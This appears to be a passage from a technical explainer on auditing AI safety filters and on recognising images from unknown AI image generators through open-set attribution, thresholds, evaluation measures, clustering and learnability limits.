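An exact match requires a model to judge every rule correctly, which gets harder as policies get longer. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's exact-match scores of 54% on 16 rules and 35% on about 29 rules would both mean that it got roughly 96% of individual rules right. Most platforms mainly need to know whether an item breaks any rule.

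gpt-oss-safeguard's collapse on longer policies is too large to explain this way. It did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and gave it the relevant parts of the policy, so operators should probably do the same, although it costs more. The poor results on invented concepts are more worrying for coverage, since a new harm may also involve concepts the model hasn't seen. But real policies are rarely as strange as these fictional ones.

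A filter's verdicts may also depend little on the policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took items that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made the items acceptable. The guard model DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases. A general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

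An auditor can check a new rule the same way, by running the filter on items that break only that rule, once with the rule in the policy and once without it. If the filter flags 90 of 100 items with the rule and 80 without it, the rule adds only 10 detections. The other 80 come from what the model learned in training, and the customer might be unable to switch those off by editing the policy.

New harms can also go undetected when a policy-reading model examines only some items. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy-reading model, gpt-oss-safeguard, can be too slow and expensive to run on everything, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. In its own similar system, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which items to examine. If those classifiers send on only 30% of the items that show a new harm, and the policy-reading model recognises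 90% of those, the system catches only 27% of the harmful items. An auditor therefore has to test the whole system and sample the items that the smaller classifiers did not send on.

Slowness may be less of a problem in future. *Jev-Guard* (2026) chooses the relevant policy and then classifies the item in an average of 240 milliseconds, with 93.7% accuracy on its developers' tests. Another small policy-reading model, *AdaGuard* (2026), reached 89% accuracy on one benchmark but only 72% on another, so accuracy on unfamiliar policies remains a problem.

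Policy-reading filters can shorten the time between discovering a harm and screening for it, since writing a rule is faster than collecting thousands of examples. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, however, that users can't make full use of their filter's flexibility without knowing which category to ask for. Someone still has to discover the harm first, so a platform using such a filter still needs people to review a random sample of what it passes.

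## Recognising unknown systems and adding them to the list

Software can help more with discovering new image generators than with discovering new harms, which content filters leave to human reviewers. A classifier that identifies which generator made an image can also label the image "unknown" when none of the known generators fits well. Operators can then search the images labelled "unknown" for a new generator and add it to the list.

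### How a classifier answers "unknown"

An attribution classifier gives an image a raw score for each known generator. A closed-set classifier names the generator with the highest score, while an open-set one first checks whether the image fits that generator well enough to pass a threshold.

The simplest checks use the raw scores. The *softmax* function converts them to probabilities that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The classifier can then reject an image if its highest probability is too low, or if the *top-class margin*, the gap between the two highest probabilities, is too small. Another check is the *energy score*,

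E = −log Σ e^score,

which is lower when the raw scores are higher overall. The table compares the checks on three invented images.

| Image | Raw scores for A, B and C | Highest probability | Margin | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 2, 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −6.0 |
| 2 | 2, −2, −3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −2.0 |
| 3 | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −2.7 |

A closed-set classifier would attribute all three to A. The margin flags only image 3. Image 2 fits A much worse than image 1 does, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so both get the same probabilities. An energy threshold of −4 would reject images 2 and 3.

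In practice, the choice of score seems to matter less. *Face-trace* (Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini, 2026) tested a classifier of AI-made faces on ten generators it had never seen. With thresholds that accepted about 95% of images from known generators, the highest-probability score rejected 44% of the unknown images and the energy score rejected 48%.

A classifier can also compare an image with stored examples. It converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and averages the features of each known generator's examples to get a centre. If a new image is too far from the nearest centre, the classifier treats its source as unknown. Raw distances can mislead because some generators' images vary more than others'. Suppose an image is 4 units from centre A and 6 from centre B, but A's images typically lie within 1 unit of their centre and B's within 3. Relative to that spread,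 the image is closer to B. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for such differences in spread.

*Representation and Reference Selection in Training-Free Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) warns that similarity can also reflect what an image shows instead of which generator made it. If all the stored examples from generator A are portraits and all those from generator B are landscapes, a portrait by B may be closest to A's examples. *ImageAttributionBench* (2026) measured how accuracy varies with similarity of subject, and concludes that current methods do not separate subject from generator well enough. An auditor should match the subjects across all the generators, as in tests of detectors.

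Developers can also train a classifier on stand-ins for unknown generators. According to Infantino and colleagues, a method called POSE artificially varies the traces of known generators to help the classifier learn the boundaries of each known class. A real new generator may leave traces that are nothing like these variations.

Unlabelled images from a tool's own traffic are more realistic stand-ins, although some of them come from known generators. *Medix* (2025) describes such traffic as a mixture,

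P(traffic) = (1 − π) × P(known) + π × P(unknown),

where π is the unknown share. A method called WOODS, which *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tests on plant photographs, trains the classifier to reject as much of the mixture as possible while limiting how many labelled known items it may reject. Rejecting everything would break that limit, so the classifier can improve only by learning what distinguishes the unknown part.

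### Choosing the threshold

An operator can set the threshold without any unknown images. The usual method is to score known images kept out of training and choose the threshold that 95% of them pass. This controls how many known images the tool rejects, but not how many unknown ones it accepts.

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 images come from unknown generators, and a tool's threshold accepts 95% of images from known generators and 40% of the rest. The tool accepts 760 known images and 80 unknown ones, and attributes each to a known generator. Even if it attributes every known image correctly, 80 of its 840 attributions (9.5%) are false. If half of the images came from unknown generators, the same tool would accept 475 known and 200 unknown images, and 200 of its 675 attributions (29.6%) would be false. A false-attribution rate measured on one platform therefore doesn't apply to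 another with a different share of images from unknown generators.

A stricter threshold might accept 80% of known images and 15% of unknown ones. In the first case, this would reduce false attributions to 30 of 670 (4.5%), but it would leave 160 known images unattributed instead of 40. A newsroom about to name a company in print should probably accept that trade, while a researcher who wants a rough count of images per generator might not.

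An operator can also use the number of rejections to estimate the minimum number of images from unknown generators. In the first case, the tool rejects 160 of 1,000 images, when it would reject only 50 if every image came from a known generator. If known images still pass at a rate of 95%, the 840 images that passed could include at most 884 × 0.95 ≈ 840 known ones, so at least 116 of the 1,000 must be unknown. The true number is higher if some unknown images also pass, as they do here.

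### Measures of open-set performance

Papers on open-set methods mostly use three measures:

- *AUROC* is another name for AUC. Here it is the probability that a random known image gets a higher confidence score than a random unknown one.
- The *false-positive rate at 95% recall* is the share of unknown images that the tool accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones. In the example it is 40%.
- The *open-set classification rate curve*, or OSCR, shows what happens as the threshold moves. It plots the share of known images that the tool accepts and names correctly against the share of unknown images that it accepts.

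The area under the OSCR curve is the probability that the tool correctly names the generator of a random image from a known generator and also scores that image higher than a random image from an unknown one. This area can't exceed the tool's closed-set accuracy, so a tool that often confuses known generators can't do well on this measure just by rejecting unknown ones.

In the first two measures, "known" is the positive answer. Infantino and colleagues instead count correct rejections as true positives, so readers have to check the definition before comparing rates between papers.

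### A test with 17 known and 10 unseen generators

Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, built a classifier that cuts an image into 64-by-64-pixel squares, scores each square against every known generator and averages the scores. The classifier relies mainly on fine texture. Its accuracy among 25 generators was 46% when the researchers removed the coarser half of the detail from test images, and 14% when they removed the finer half.

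The open-set test used OpenFake, a collection of images from 27 generators. Seventeen generators were drawn at random for training and the other 10 held out, and this was repeated with five different draws. On average, the classifier identified the right generator for 95.8% of images from the 17 known ones. Its AUROC was 0.896, and the area under its OSCR curve was 0.875, reaching 0.918 in the best draw.

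Misnaming known images accounts for the 0.021 gap between the two areas. Ranking unknown images too high has about five times the effect, leaving the AUROC 0.104 below a perfect score.

The researchers also give the share of images rejected for each held-out generator, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. Averaged over all the draws, the classifier rejected about 52% of unknown images and accepted about 48%, which is its false-positive rate at 95% recall. Infantino and colleagues' tool accepted 52% at nearly the same setting, although it has a different design and they tested it only on faces. Both tools accepted about half of unknown images despite an AUROC of almost 0.9.

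The paper's main text describes the confidence score as the top-class margin, but the supplement describes it as the highest probability, so anyone reproducing the test should also check which one it used.

### Why close relatives are the hardest unknowns

The average of 52% hides enormous differences between generators.

| Held-out generator | Share of images rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
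| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 84% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) | 41% |
| SDXL EpicRealism | 26% |
| SDXL Juggernaut | 18% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

EpicRealism and Juggernaut are fine-tuned versions of SDXL. Related models often share weights or an *autoencoder*, the component that turns a model's internal representation into pixels, so their images have nearly the same fine texture. If the parent or a sibling is among the known generators, an image from the fine-tune fits a known class very well. A threshold strict enough to reject that image would also reject many images from that known generator.

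The result for Stable Diffusion 3.5 supports this explanation. Despite its name, the model is a new design with a new autoencoder, and the classifier rejected nearly all of its images. However, it was held out in only one draw.

The classifier also attributed most images from DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 to known generators, although neither has a listed relative among the 27 generators. They may share undisclosed components with a known generator, or their images may have similar textures. For related generators, the rejection rate can also depend on which one is known. The classifier rejected 3% of Midjourney 6's images when Midjourney 7 was among the known generators, but 69% of Midjourney 7's images when Midjourney 6 was known.

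Labelling a Juggernaut image "SDXL" is an error only if the registry counts versions instead of families. When all 27 generators were known, the classifier misnamed 5% of images, but about 85% of those errors stayed within a family or confused neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion. The remaining errors affected fewer than 1% of images. An auditor can therefore score a tool both by version and by family. If the suspected model is available, the descent tests described earlier may resolve cases that are unclear from its images alone.

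### From rejected images to a new class

The rejected images may come from several new generators, and some will be known images that scored badly. To turn them into new entries, an operator has to

1. group the rejected images by similarity;
2. pick out groups that are large and compact enough to come from one source;
3. identify the source with outside evidence;
4. collect confirmed samples from it;
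5. add a class and reset the threshold;
6. retest the old classes.

Infantino and colleagues automated the first two steps. Their tool compares each rejected image with the groups it has already found and stores images that match none of them. Once it has stored 700, a clustering program searches them for dense groups and leaves out stray images. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance. A group becomes a new class if it contains at least 300 images that lie close enough together.

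The researchers started with seven groups and then added images from three more generators. The tool found all three. The *purity* of the new groups, meaning the share of images from each group's main generator, ranged from 95% to almost 100%. Most of the known images that the tool had wrongly rejected stayed in storage and did not contaminate the groups.

When the researchers grouped images from all ten unseen generators at once, they got ten groups with an overall purity of 88%. The count was correct partly by luck, because the program split DALL-E 1's images into two groups but merged those from Nvidia's Sana and Tencent's Hunyuan into one.

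Livne and colleagues' program sorted images from ten unseen generators into five to nine groups, mainly because it merged closely related generators. An auditor who counts groups is therefore likely to undercount new generators. The researchers report a purity of 98% for a draw with seven groups, but purity in the usual sense can't exceed 70% when seven groups contain ten equally common generators. Their figure apparently measures something else, such as how rarely a generator's images end up in different groups.

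Ordinary editing makes grouping much harder. In a separate test without the rejection step, Infantino and colleagues grouped unedited images with a purity of 89%. One random edit, such as compression, cropping or a brightness change, reduced this to 47%, and three edits reduced it to 29%. Images that have passed through several apps may therefore be of little use for discovering a generator, even if the tool correctly rejects them.

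The minimum group size also delays discovery. If a tool rejects 48% of a new generator's images, it must receive about 625 before it has stored 300. If it rejects only 3%, as Livne and colleagues' classifier did with DALL·E 3, it must receive 10,000. The generators that the tool misattributes most often therefore take the longest to discover.

A compact group of images may have a source other than a new generator. An app may have compressed a known generator's images in a new way, or the images may be genuine photographs, which a tool trained only on AI images has no class for. An auditor can look for a watermark, a post that names the generator or a recent registry entry, then make images with the suspected generator and check whether they fall into the group.

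### Adding a class from a few samples

Ten images confirmed to come from a new generator can be enough to define a rough class for it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution*, divided 45 generators into three sets, trained a model on two sets and tested it on the third, then rotated the sets. The model averaged the features of ten samples from each new generator and assigned every other image to the nearest average. It was right 75.3% of the time with five new generators to choose from and 53.5% with 15, compared with 20% and 6.7% for guessing. Accuracy rose quickly up to ten samples per generator and more slowly after that.

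The task was easier than real use because the researchers deliberately excluded fine-tuned variants and took every test image from one of the listed generators, so the model never had to answer "unknown". Even so, with 15 generators, nearly half of its attributions were wrong. That accuracy may be good enough to sort images for a reviewer, but it isn't good enough to accuse a company.

Larger samples give much better results. Livne and colleagues extended their classifiers from 17 to all 27 generators by retraining only the last layer, which took about two minutes. With hundreds of training images per generator, accuracy on the ten new generators was 85.1%. Accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%, so errors on them rose by more than half.

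Some of that loss is unavoidable, because each new class adds another possible wrong answer. Full retraining would probably recover part of it. The quick update averaged 90.3% over all 27 generators, against 95.0% for a classifier trained on all of them from the start. An operator could use the quick update first and retrain fully later, retesting every old class after each.

### Learning from unlabelled traffic

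Image attribution tools, like adaptive text detectors, can learn from unlabelled traffic before anyone has confirmed samples of a new generator. Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, tried this with a classifier that decides only whether DALL·E 3 made an image. They first trained it on 200 DALL·E 3 images and 67 from each of three other generators. They then added 67 unlabelled images from each of 14 sources and trained it to treat them all as "not DALL·E 3", without letting its error measure on the labelled images more than double. One of the 14 sources was DALL·E 3 itself, so those images were mislabelled, but the limit on error kept this from doing much harm.

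Images from Midjourney, Firefly and SDXL were the hardest to distinguish from DALL·E 3's. On these three, *average precision*, which summarises precision across thresholds and is 1 for a perfect ranking, rose from 0.903 to 0.928. Results on the three generators in the labelled data barely changed. An alternative method, which trained the classifier on its own high-confidence labels, reached 0.923.

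These gains are modest. All three of the hard generators were among the 14 unlabelled sources, so the results are evidence that a tool can learn from a new generator's images before anyone labels them, but not that it will do better on a generator whose images it has not received.

A tool for a single generator can also produce many false attributions when that generator is rare. Thieu and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its DALL·E 3 classifier flagged roughly 5% to 10% of images from other AI models. If DALL·E 3 made 50 of 1,000 AI images and the classifier caught all 50, it would also flag about 48 to 95 of the other 950, so about half to two-thirds of its attributions would be false.

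### What theory rules out

No method that trains only on known data can work for every possible unknown. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls the problem *learnable* for a given set of situations if some algorithm's error gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable in all of them as its training data grow. The paper proves that the problem isn't learnable if the set includes every possible combination of known and unknown data.

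Unknown systems are hard to recognise when their images share textures with those from known systems. Suppose 10% of images from known systems and 10% from unknown systems have textures that nobody can tell apart. Accepting those textures as known misattributes 10% of the unknown systems' images, and rejecting them leaves 10% of the known systems' images unattributed. If 20% of all images come from unknown systems, accepting produces errors on 2% of all images and rejecting on 8%. If 80% do, accepting produces errors on 8% and rejecting on 2%. The training data contain no images from unknown systems, so developers can't use them to determine which rule is better or which textures overlap.

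Fang and colleagues also prove that, for many kinds of classifier, the problem can remain unlearnable even if known and unknown data never overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and a new image in a gap could belong to an unknown class or to a part of a known class that the examples missed. The training data fit both possibilities. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar limits for AUC in a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, so choosing a better threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

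*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened one of these limits but also found conditions that avoid it. It disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper by showing that a lack of overlap between known and unknown items doesn't always make the problem learnable, even with no restriction on the type of classifier and no fixed limit on the number of examples. But the problem becomes learnable if known and unknown items always lie more than some fixed distance apart. A tool given this distance could accept every image within it of a known example and reject the rest. It would never accept an unknown image, and it would reject fewer known ones as it was given more examples.

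Such a distance is plausible for Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which the classifier nearly always rejected. It is much less plausible for a fine-tuned version of SDXL, whose images may differ from SDXL's less than SDXL's own images differ from one another. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. A high benchmark score may therefore depend as much on which unknown generators were chosen as on the tool.

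The impossibility results apply to a tool that learns only from known data and must handle every possible unknown. Operators can also collect unlabelled traffic and confirmed samples, and they can name just the model family when versions are too similar to tell apart. They can control the share of images from known generators that they reject, as long as those images resemble the ones used to set the threshold. They can measure the share of images from unknown generators that they accept only for generators they have tested. A vendor that claims to reject 90% of images from unknown generators should name those generators and explain how closely they are related to the known ones.
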